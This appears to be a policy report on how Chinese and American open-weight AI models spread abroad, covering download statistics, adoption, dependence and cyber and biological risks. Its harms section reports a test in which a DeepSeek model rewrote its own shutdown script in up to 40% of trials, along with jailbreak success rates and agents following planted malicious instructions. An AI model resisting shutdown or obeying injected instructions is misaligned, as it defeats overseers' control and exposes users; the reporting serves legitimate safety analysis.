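According to figures Hugging Face published on 14 August 2026, Qwen models had been downloaded 2,045 million times so far that year, more than three times as many as Google's (418 million) and Meta's (227 million) combined (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

According to the same report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Qwen, 4.7 times the number based on Llama, and developers were adding 180 to 210 a day. That pace seems to have held. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's autumn report, puts the total above 170,000 at the end of November, which is roughly what that rate would produce. Many of these models probably have almost no users, since 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* reports that 85.6% of all models on Hugging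 Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

Alibaba claims higher numbers, saying that Qwen has passed 3 billion downloads and has more than 300,000 derivatives. TNW points out in *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* that Hugging Face's data support neither number. Rai describes the 3 billion as downloads over six months. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes it in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) as the total since the first Qwen release on all platforms, including ModelScope. CCPIT's version fits the other data better. Lambert and Brand's 942 million up to March plus Hugging Face's 2,045 million for 2026 comes to just under 3 billion, even with January and February counted twice.

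The gap in derivative counts may come from different definitions. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. A company that wants a large number can use the looser definition and still report an accurate count.

### Why published shares disagree

Three counts that use data from the same website give different download shares for China and the United States. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports 17.1% of recent downloads for China and 15.8% for the United States. Hugging Face's spring report gives China 41%, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds the American share, 36.5%. Lambert and Brand's totals give China 56% and the United States 35%.

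| Source | Models counted | Period | China | United States | China's part of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | All types, released within the period | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Hugging Face, spring report | Models on the site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | 61% |

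The counts in the last column differ much less than those in the two before it. The main difference between the counts is how many downloads they assign to neither country. *Economies of Open Intelligence* assigns 33.8% to individuals with no known affiliation and another 23.8% to international or online groups. Many of these individuals and groups repackage companies' models. One group, lmstudio-community, converts models to run on ordinary computers and accounts for 16.4% of downloads. Lambert and Brand track only the original models of known developers, so almost all of their data can be assigned to a country.

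If someone in Berlin fine-tunes Qwen and others download the result, a researcher can count those downloads as German or as Chinese, and the choice can more than double a country's apparent share. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the first method for its headline shares and the second for some other analyses, where it traces each model back to its earliest known ancestor. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports data from the same project, but only for popular new models, with China at 44.2% and the United States at 27.9%. Unaffiliated users have only 13.9% in that data, which suggests that much of their share has moved to the original developers.

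*Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models, including image generators, speech recognisers and programs that sort text into categories. This gives large companies a smaller share than a count limited to language models would, because hobbyists are especially active in image generation, where they publish thousands of small add-ons for particular artistic styles.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* also filters its data more strictly. It uses internal Hugging Face records that count each user at most once per model per day, which removes many automated repeats. The main analysis also excludes downloads of models more than a year old, because software keeps fetching old American models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, long after most people have stopped choosing them. This makes the data a better guide to current choices, but it leaves out people who still use Llama 3.1 on purpose.

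The counts also cover different periods, and China's share was rising quickly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ends its count in August 2025, only weeks after Lambert and Brand's crossover, whereas the other two include the months in which Qwen's lead widened. None of the three percentages is wrong, so a writer can cite a respectable figure to show China as either dominant or barely ahead.

### Small models and frontier ability

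Most downloads are of models far less capable than the ones that worry governments. Among models that declare their size, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%, according to theCUBE Research, which draws on Hugging Face's August report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* puts the median downloaded model in 2025 at 406 million parameters, barely more than in 2023. The mean size rose from 827 million to about 20 billion over the same period because a minority of users moved to very large models.

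Even after excluding the small classifiers and search tools that inflate these totals, Lambert and Brand find that about three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Qwen's smallest third-generation model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had 108 million downloads by May 2026, while DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion, had 25 million. The small Qwen model runs on a phone and can label emails or tidy up text. Each download of it counts the same as a download of Kimi K3, which is more than 4,000 times its size.

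Qwen's overall lead comes largely from small models. It has 44% of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, but DeepSeek leads among models above 250 billion, with 47%. Between 100 and 250 billion, the leader is an American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 6.1 million for the next model in that class.

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric:

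RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

The score divides a model's downloads since release by the number that the tenth-ranked model in its size class had received at the same age. A score of 1 means that the two have been downloaded equally often. The score uses the tenth-ranked model rather than the average because one very popular model can raise an average tenfold. After 180 days OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. American companies can still win users for large open models when they publish good ones, which is not apparent from raw download totals.

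Even a perfect count of large-model downloads would be a poor measure of effects abroad. One cloud company can serve a million people from a single copy of Kimi K3, and one competent criminal group can do serious damage with a single copy. A hundred million downloads of a tiny model may add little to the number of people served or the damage done. Download totals are better evidence of which developers' models other programmers build on and whose next release they are likely to try.

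### Which models scientists use

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured uptake among researchers. Dunivin searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models and trained classifiers to discard false matches, such as solar power papers that seemed to mention the model SOLAR. Other classifiers removed papers that only discussed a model or acknowledged using one for help with the writing. This left 157,446 papers, published between January 2023 and June 2026, that used a language model in research or studied one. The classifier that separated use from mention was 89% accurate on labelled passages.

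Papers that used several model families often compared them, and such comparisons include Qwen almost by default. Dunivin therefore focused mainly on the 40% of papers that used a single family, since their authors had chosen it over the alternatives. In this group, OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% of papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Qwen rose to 22.0%, while Llama fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6%. DeepSeek reached only 3.0%, despite its large share of tokens on OpenRouter. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of the papers that used several families, nearly as often as GPT.

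Dunivin also looked at where authors worked, which hardly any other study of uptake has done. The data included the country of the first or last author's institution for 48,129 single-family papers. After adjusting for publication date and field, Dunivin estimates that in 2026 authors used a Chinese open-weight model in 37.1% of papers with a Chinese institution and in 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China, up from 0.3% in 2023. Researchers in China used open models from other countries slightly less often than researchers elsewhere did, so they showed no general preference for open weights.

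Part of Qwen's rise in science comes from Chinese researchers using a Chinese model, which is not an effect abroad. But about one in eleven papers with no link to China now relies on a Chinese open model, up from almost none three years earlier, which is solid evidence of spread across borders. The true share may be higher, because country data exist for only 39.5% of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026, and articles usually appear months after the work. Scientists are unusual users, with more technical skill than most and a professional reason to want a model that doesn't change.

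### Where the other users are

Outside science, nearly all the national figures are based on the developer's country rather than the user's. A download of Qwen counts as Chinese whether the user is in China or Vietnam, although only the download in Vietnam is an example of cross-border spread.

The indirect evidence is mixed on how much of Qwen's uptake is outside China. Hugging Face finds that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, often because those models handle the local language best, which suggests that much of Qwen's uptake is in China. But China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so many users there rely on ModelScope or unofficial mirror sites. Hugging Face's counts may therefore overrepresent foreign users. The size of any such bias is hard to estimate because people can get round the block and one mirror can supply many users.

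In January 2026, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute published estimates of DeepSeek's market share, including 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. DeepSeek is evidently strong where American services are restricted, blocked or expensive. However, much of this use probably goes through DeepSeek's free chatbot, so the estimates are much better evidence of the spread of the service than of the model weights.

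The security companies SentinelOne and Censys came closer to mapping the weights themselves. They scanned the internet for computers running Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own machine, and in January 2026 they reported about 175,000 publicly reachable ones in 130 countries. A little over 30% were in China. The most common model families on these machines were Llama, Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2, even though Qwen had passed Llama in downloads months earlier. The scan missed computers behind firewalls, which must include most of those used by businesses and governments.

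None of these sources is enough to work out how many of Qwen's 2,045 million downloads came from outside China, let alone how many came from Kenya or Germany. A government would have to ask its country's hospitals and companies to find out how many of them run a Chinese or American open model.

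## What foreign users gain and what they come to depend on

A hospital in Nairobi that downloads Kimi K3 gets only a very large file. To use it, the hospital needs chips to run the model, a reliable power supply, engineers to keep it working and, for most medical purposes, data to adapt it. Downloads in a country can therefore rise steeply while people there can do little more with AI than before.

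### From a file to a working system

Chips are the largest obstacle to running a leading model. Kimi K3 fills about twenty data-centre chips, and manufacturers usually put eight in a server, so a buyer needs three servers. At an assumed 25,000 dollars a chip, the 24 chips cost 600,000 dollars, before networking and cooling. The servers draw around 30 kilowatts at full load, roughly the average use of 25 American homes. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in the same format, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes and runs on a laptop costing perhaps 1,000 dollars. It can summarise a letter or sort emails, but it is far weaker at long or difficult tasks.

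Owning hardware saves money only if it is heavily used. A ministry that uses 5% of its servers' capacity spends twenty times as much on hardware per answer as a company that uses all of its own. Many foreign users would therefore spend less by renting an open model from a host with thousands of customers. In an account of research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, MIT Sloan compares such hosts to Red Hat, which sells support for the free operating system Linux. Any host can offer the same weights, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. But renting sends the customer's data to the host, which may be in another country.

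Some countries have hardly any suitable chips to rent or buy. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, nine of which had no graphics processors in them, the chips that AI models normally run on. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, adds that running another country's model cheaply does not give a country the capacity to train a model or adapt one to its own laws and languages.

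Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, give rough costs for what a state without a leading AI company might want.

| Capability | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language | Under 10 million dollars per model |
| Independent testing, and staff who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Domestic computers to run models for government and vital services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
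| Training a leading model in late 2027 | 1 to 3 billion dollars per model |

Free weights spare a country the cost in the last row but not the costs in the other three. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing beyond the computing needed to run it. This is a notable concession from the head of Anthropic, which sells only hosted access, but it leaves out the staff, who may cost more in a single year than adapting the model did.

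The cost of running a model, which is part of the obstacle, is falling. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited by Gomes, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A country that can't afford to run today's best model may be able to run an equally good one in a few years, though richer countries will be using something better by then.

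### How much money open models save

Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* used OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. It found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run, according to Conffab's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?* Closed models still had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. Those shares imply that buyers paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones.

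The estimate of $24.8 billion for 2025, which American Action Forum cites, comes from this research. Nagle and Yue calculated that the average price would fall by more than 70% if buyers moved from closed models to open ones that were both better and cheaper, and they scaled that saving up to the whole market. The figure is the additional money buyers could have saved, not what open weights had already saved them. It covers buyers everywhere, including those in the countries that released the models. It also depends on other buyers resembling OpenRouter's customers, who can change models by editing a line of code, whereas a bank that has spent months testing one model can't switch so easily.

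Many OpenRouter customers have since moved to open models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open models later handled 69.1% of tokens, compared with about 20% in Nagle and Yue's data. Nobody seems to have repeated the savings estimate with the new shares or split it by country.

American companies that run Chinese models are foreign users too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated why companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models. They found that companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open model competes at the same price and performance. Both committees regard the spread of Chinese models as a threat and want fewer companies to use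 them, so they have little reason to exaggerate the benefits.

### Languages, private data and research

A government whose language large developers neglect can fine-tune a good open model on local text instead of training one from scratch. The Sovereign AI Index, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tracks such efforts outside the United States and China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, published in Consensus Drift by one of the index's co-authors, analyses the data up to January 2026. Of 50 government-backed language-model projects, 40 disclose how they built their models, and 23 of those adapted an existing open model for at least part of the work.

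The 23 projects account for 36 uses of a base model, because some use more than one. Llama accounts for 14 of these uses, models from the French company Mistral for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Qwen for 5. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan, Greece and Chile all have national or regional models built on Llama. Only one project in the Index used Qwen before 2025. Four more followed in 2025, two in Thailand and one each in Uganda and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati model, K2-Think, came out only months after the country announced a huge data-centre project with American companies.

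South-East Asian developers have avoided relying on one country's models. SEA-LION, Singapore's programme for the region's languages, has released versions built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. According to Sharma, the region's flagship models mix American and Chinese bases as a deliberate hedge against depending on either country. SEA-LION's engineers can compare how well each base handles Thai or Tamil, and if one supplier stops publishing models, they already know how to work with another's.

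The Index's count of projects is weaker evidence of benefit than it may seem, because a government can announce a national model that few citizens use, or that is barely better in the local language than the model it started from. But 43 of the 50 projects have published their weights or say they will, so a neighbouring country that shares the language can use the result without paying for the work again.

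Keeping data private by running a model locally depends on hardware. Gomes points out that data centres in most countries lack the chips for advanced models, so users there must choose between a limited model on ordinary servers and a better one abroad. The hospital in Nairobi may have to accept worse summaries of its patient records to keep them in Kenya.

With the weights, researchers can examine and alter the numbers inside a model, whereas hosted access only lets them study its answers. They can do this on small models with modest equipment, which may help explain why about one in eleven papers with no visible link to China relied on a Chinese open model in 2026.

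### Protection against being cut off

The American directive of June 2026 showed how quickly users of a hosted model can lose it. The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic could not separate them from Americans at short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses that had built the models into their work lost access in the middle of tasks, including those using them through large cloud platforms. Foreign users got the more widely available model back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight.

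In February, before the June directive, CNAS (2026) observed that many countries developing their own AI were already hedging against Washington changing the rules or restricting access. The directive would not have affected a company that ran Llama or Qwen on its own servers. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), written by an employee of a company that develops open models, describes the difference as one between renting and owning. The comparison is fair if the user also controls the hardware, but a ministry that runs Qwen on an American cloud still depends on an American provider.

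A fallback also has to be good enough for the job. Woodward and Rogoyski think states can use models behind the frontier for much routine cyber defence, such as sorting through security logs and reviewing code. An older or weaker model may not be good enough to find new flaws before an attacker does.

### The dependence argument

Sharma argues that free weights may still leave a country dependent on their supplier. Her argument has four steps:

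1. Free, capable weights lead foreign governments and companies to build on them.
2. Users also need chips, cloud services and training, which Chinese companies sell or provide around the weights.
3. As users accumulate adapted models, software and engineers trained on a Chinese model family, changing to another becomes more expensive.
4. Users need each new release to keep up, and they have to go back to the supplier for it.

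If all four hold, the supplier, or the state behind it, can raise prices, attach conditions or stop publishing, and users will find it hard to refuse or leave.

Sharma compares this to telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia 1.5 billion dollars in state credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and lost so much bargaining power that it later split the follow-on work between ZTE and its Chinese rival Huawei. The United States has approved 4.98 billion dollars to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Nobody has publicly confirmed that China used a backdoor in Huawei equipment for state espionage. In Sharma's view, China's power came from being the supplier that buyers had to return to.

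There is decent evidence that China is trying to repeat this. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. In August 2025 DeepSeek published a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers could run its spring 2026 model on the day it came out. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan.

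In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimated a model of developers' choices from Hugging Face data and found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Developers who release their models for free anyway must be counting mainly on later returns, which they may not get. The finding covers developers in general, so it is not evidence of a specifically Chinese plan.

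In 2025, the Malaysian government announced what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma uses the case to show how much of the technology around a "sovereign" model can be Chinese, though she notes that it also showed Washington's leverage. Malaysians could still download DeepSeek's weights, but their government had given up, at least in public, the plan to run them on Chinese hardware.

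### Where the comparison with Huawei fails

A country can keep a weights file for good and, unlike a Huawei base station, copy it as often as it likes. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* makes a similar contrast with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, through which Beijing offers development finance. Releasing money for a project is a long and complicated process, whereas China has already handed over the models. Once people in Nairobi and Jakarta have a model, Beijing can't hold it back to get its way, as a lender can with the next instalment.

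Users can also adopt a Chinese model without the rest of the package. Sharma reports that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and that African national AI projects depend heavily on American clouds and grants. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes a US federal programme that helps groups of American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. A country that runs Chinese weights may therefore still depend mostly on the United States, which has more control over the chips and clouds it uses.

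Switching costs are harder to judge, but they look small beside those in telecommunications. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open model to a national language at less than 10 million dollars. A ministry that has kept its training text and test questions could adapt a different model for no more than that, since it would not have to collect them again. Changing software and staff habits adds to the cost, and the House committee says that replacing a model can take months. Removing radios from American towns, by comparison, has taken years. On OpenRouter, where switching is easiest, customers have dropped one leading model family for another within months.

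The strongest argument that foreign users become dependent is that they need the next release. An old model still works, but it lacks information about recent events and new software, and users elsewhere will have something better. The harm depends on how the model is used. A clinic that translates appointment letters with it can keep it for years, while a company that sells programming tools may lose its customers within a year. Even then, the company needs a good new model, but not necessarily from the same supplier. China gains power over a company that uses a Chinese model only if the best affordable alternatives are also Chinese or the company can't switch.

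The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically would only swap one dependency for another. But dependence on an open model is less severe than dependence on a hosted one, because the developer can only withhold later improvements, while a hosted model's provider can cut off access immediately. The warning applies more strongly to a European company that uses Chinese weights through a Chinese cloud, since it can lose both access and later improvements.

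Sharma herself calls the dependence shallow for now. A ministry that can retrain on an American model next quarter is not yet locked in. The forecast depends on whether adapted models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move them. One sign of this would be if South-East Asian developers stopped using a mix of base models. In January 2026, however, the Sovereign AI Index showed that national projects had used Llama almost three times as often as Qwen.

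### Closing after others have come to rely on openness

Many national projects had used Llama, so Meta's plans mattered more to them than China's did. In spring 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company's new model, Muse Spark, "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta still published some open models, including Muse Glimmer, which *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) describes as small enough for a personal device. But a government that had planned to build its next national model on a large new Llama had to find a different base model. Consensus Drift adds that Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach.

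A decision by Beijing could affect several suppliers at once. China's draft controls would still allow open release through automatic licences, but officials can change or refuse a licence more easily than they can create a licensing system. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open weights. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. It expects a cutoff to hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, goes further and predicts that the most powerful Chinese models will probably not remain freely downloadable.

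How much harm a country does when it stops releasing open-weight models depends on the comparison. Every user who wanted the next model is worse off than if releases had continued, but many are still better off than if the country had never published anything, because they had years of free use. Contract lawyers draw a similar distinction between losing what one was promised and ending up worse off for having trusted the promise, and the second loss is the more serious complaint.

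A simple sum shows when it arises. Let a be the yearly advantage of the open model over the best alternative, T the number of years before the user has to switch, and s the cost of switching. The user's net gain from having relied on the model is

N = aT − s

Suppose a ministry gains 3 million dollars a year from a Chinese model and would need 5 million to move to another. If it has to move after one year, it is 2 million worse off than if it had never adopted the model. If it moves after three years, it is 4 million better off. When a developer stops releasing open weights, the most harm therefore falls on recent adopters who have spent heavily on adaptation. Unlike customers of a hosted service, they can keep running the old version and choose when to move, which gives them more time to recover the expense.

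The sum leaves out alternatives that disappear before the closure. If free Chinese models lead a country to abandon its own training programme, or drive another open developer out of business, users may have worse options after the closure than they would have had without the releases. Consensus Drift found that no new national project in the Index chose a Mistral base from February to the end of 2025, while Qwen gained one every quarter. Chinese competition may be part of the reason, though several European countries were by then training models from scratch, which would help protect them if a foreign supplier closed.

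Gomes expects that if governments restricted open weights without offering an alternative, some people in poorer countries would turn to unofficial copies and unapproved tools, some would depend more on foreign clouds, and others would move to providers outside Western regulation. His evidence comes from related cases. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least 160 million dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, and in a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. These cases suggest that evasion is likely, but they do not show how much use would continue despite the restrictions. People could easily get smuggled copies of old models, but not of new ones that developers had kept secret.

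Closed alternatives carry their own risk of withdrawal. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) discusses a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation that gives health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries grants, technical help and credits for using Anthropic's models. The partnership will pay for real services, but it also ties the programmes to one company's model and leaves their future uncertain once the subsidy fades. A clinic that lost its subsidy would have no old version of the model to fall back on.

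A third country can also cut users off from a developer's models. The American government has reportedly considered making US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A Kenyan company that runs Qwen on an American cloud could then lose access to the model even though neither Kenya nor China had changed its policy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own lawfully obtained copies of models, and the computers to run them, instead of assuming that a download site or cloud will always offer them. A government that intends to stop releases could reduce the damage by announcing this well in advance, so that users can test another base model before they need it.

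## Harms and strategic costs in other countries

A release can harm people in a country where nobody uses the model. Criminals abroad may use it to attack the country's banks, and a hostile army or intelligence service may adapt it. If the country has leading AI companies, the release may also help their competitors catch up. Government laboratories have measured the models' capabilities in some detail, but the record of actual harm is short and hard to interpret.

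### Why safeguards end at the download

A company that hosts a model trains it to refuse harmful requests and also runs separate programs on its servers that block some requests and answers and flag suspicious accounts. A downloaded copy comes without those programs, and its user can train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee say that removing the safeguards from the newest open model from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

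Checks that run on the provider's server can greatly change how a model behaves. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the research organisation Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. The test measured the model's own behaviour, not misuse by people, but it suggests that a hosted model's safety can depend heavily on software that isn't released with the weights. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, sees the popularity of Chinese open models as exposing the limits of safeguards that only developers control.

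Known cases of misuse come disproportionately from hosted models, because providers can monitor how those models are used. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic spotted the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open model on its own computers, no provider would have had logs to inspect. A short list of cases involving downloaded weights is therefore poor evidence that such cases are rare.

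### Official tests of hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 through hosted access. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It scores how far the model gets towards an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model for such work. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

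The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

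With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can keep trying. If the rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker would fare worse against a real company, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. At a real company, an early failure could alert a security team and spoil later attempts.

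The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to compare ability alone. They did not have to do this with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

UK AISI also measured how far open models trail closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. It cautioned that its results could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large advance that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

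Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview within about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in portraying open models as dangerous. But on 17 September CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute then found that the model was more than twice as capable of developing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

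In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are most relevant to unskilled users and people who use the models through a hosting service.

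CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were twelve times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had planted in their material. The likely victim is the foreign company that chose to adopt the model, whereas a bank that someone attacks with GLM-5.3 made no such choice.

The same abilities help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before anyone else, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An open model gives similar help to a small company or volunteer project that Anthropic would never have selected. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how quickly people install the fixes, and a hospital with old computers and no security staff may be slow.

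### The attacks on Korean financial companies

In late September and early October 2026, someone hacked South Korean financial companies. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that by 14 October the regulator had counted 16 affected companies and about 100,000 exposed personal records. The records included names, contact details and national registration numbers. About 25,000 of the victims were Shinhan Bank customers, and some of their incomes and loan limits also leaked. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, calls the breaches the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

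*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that searches networks for weaknesses by itself. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. In separate sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The police had not identified anyone by 8 October, and most of the 28 internet addresses they had found served only to hide the attacker's traces.

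This is the best public evidence that criminals have used Chinese open-weight models against people in another country. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of publishing the weights, because it is unclear from Lee's account whether the attacker downloaded DeepSeek's model or paid for access to it. If the requests went through DeepSeek's own servers, DeepSeek could have monitored and blocked them, and the attack would have been possible even if the weights had stayed private.

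The banks' weak defences also contributed. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial companies it reviewed, and its chairman admitted that the official response had been inadequate even in some very basic areas. A modest model may be enough against such targets. The attacker relied less on GLM-5.3, which CAISI ranked as the most capable open model for this work, than on one of DeepSeek's lighter and cheaper Flash models. A model like V4.1-Flash would almost certainly fall below China's proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters.

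### Biological risk

CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) cites a virology test on which DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6%, while the human average was 22.6%. Such a test shows that a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work. Someone with good answers still has to obtain materials and carry out delicate procedures, and a beginner may fail at those for reasons that written answers can't address.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either leading AI models or only the internet, and gave both groups the same harmless tasks. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished that the results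 do not rule out a moderate benefit from AI, and the models dated from summer 2025 and were far less capable than later ones.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a malicious downloader could do with it. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this copy was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and only marginally better at biology than existing open models. Testing an altered copy is the right approach for open weights because an attacker may modify the published model before using it.

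There appears to be no public record of a biological attack prepared with an open-weight model. That is less reassuring than it would be for bank fraud, because a single successful biological attack could do more damage than thousands of data breaches. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests, so the gap of four to seven months may not apply to biology.

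### Removing dangerous material before release

Since a downloader can undo refusals, a developer may try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and whose weights it published early the next month. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

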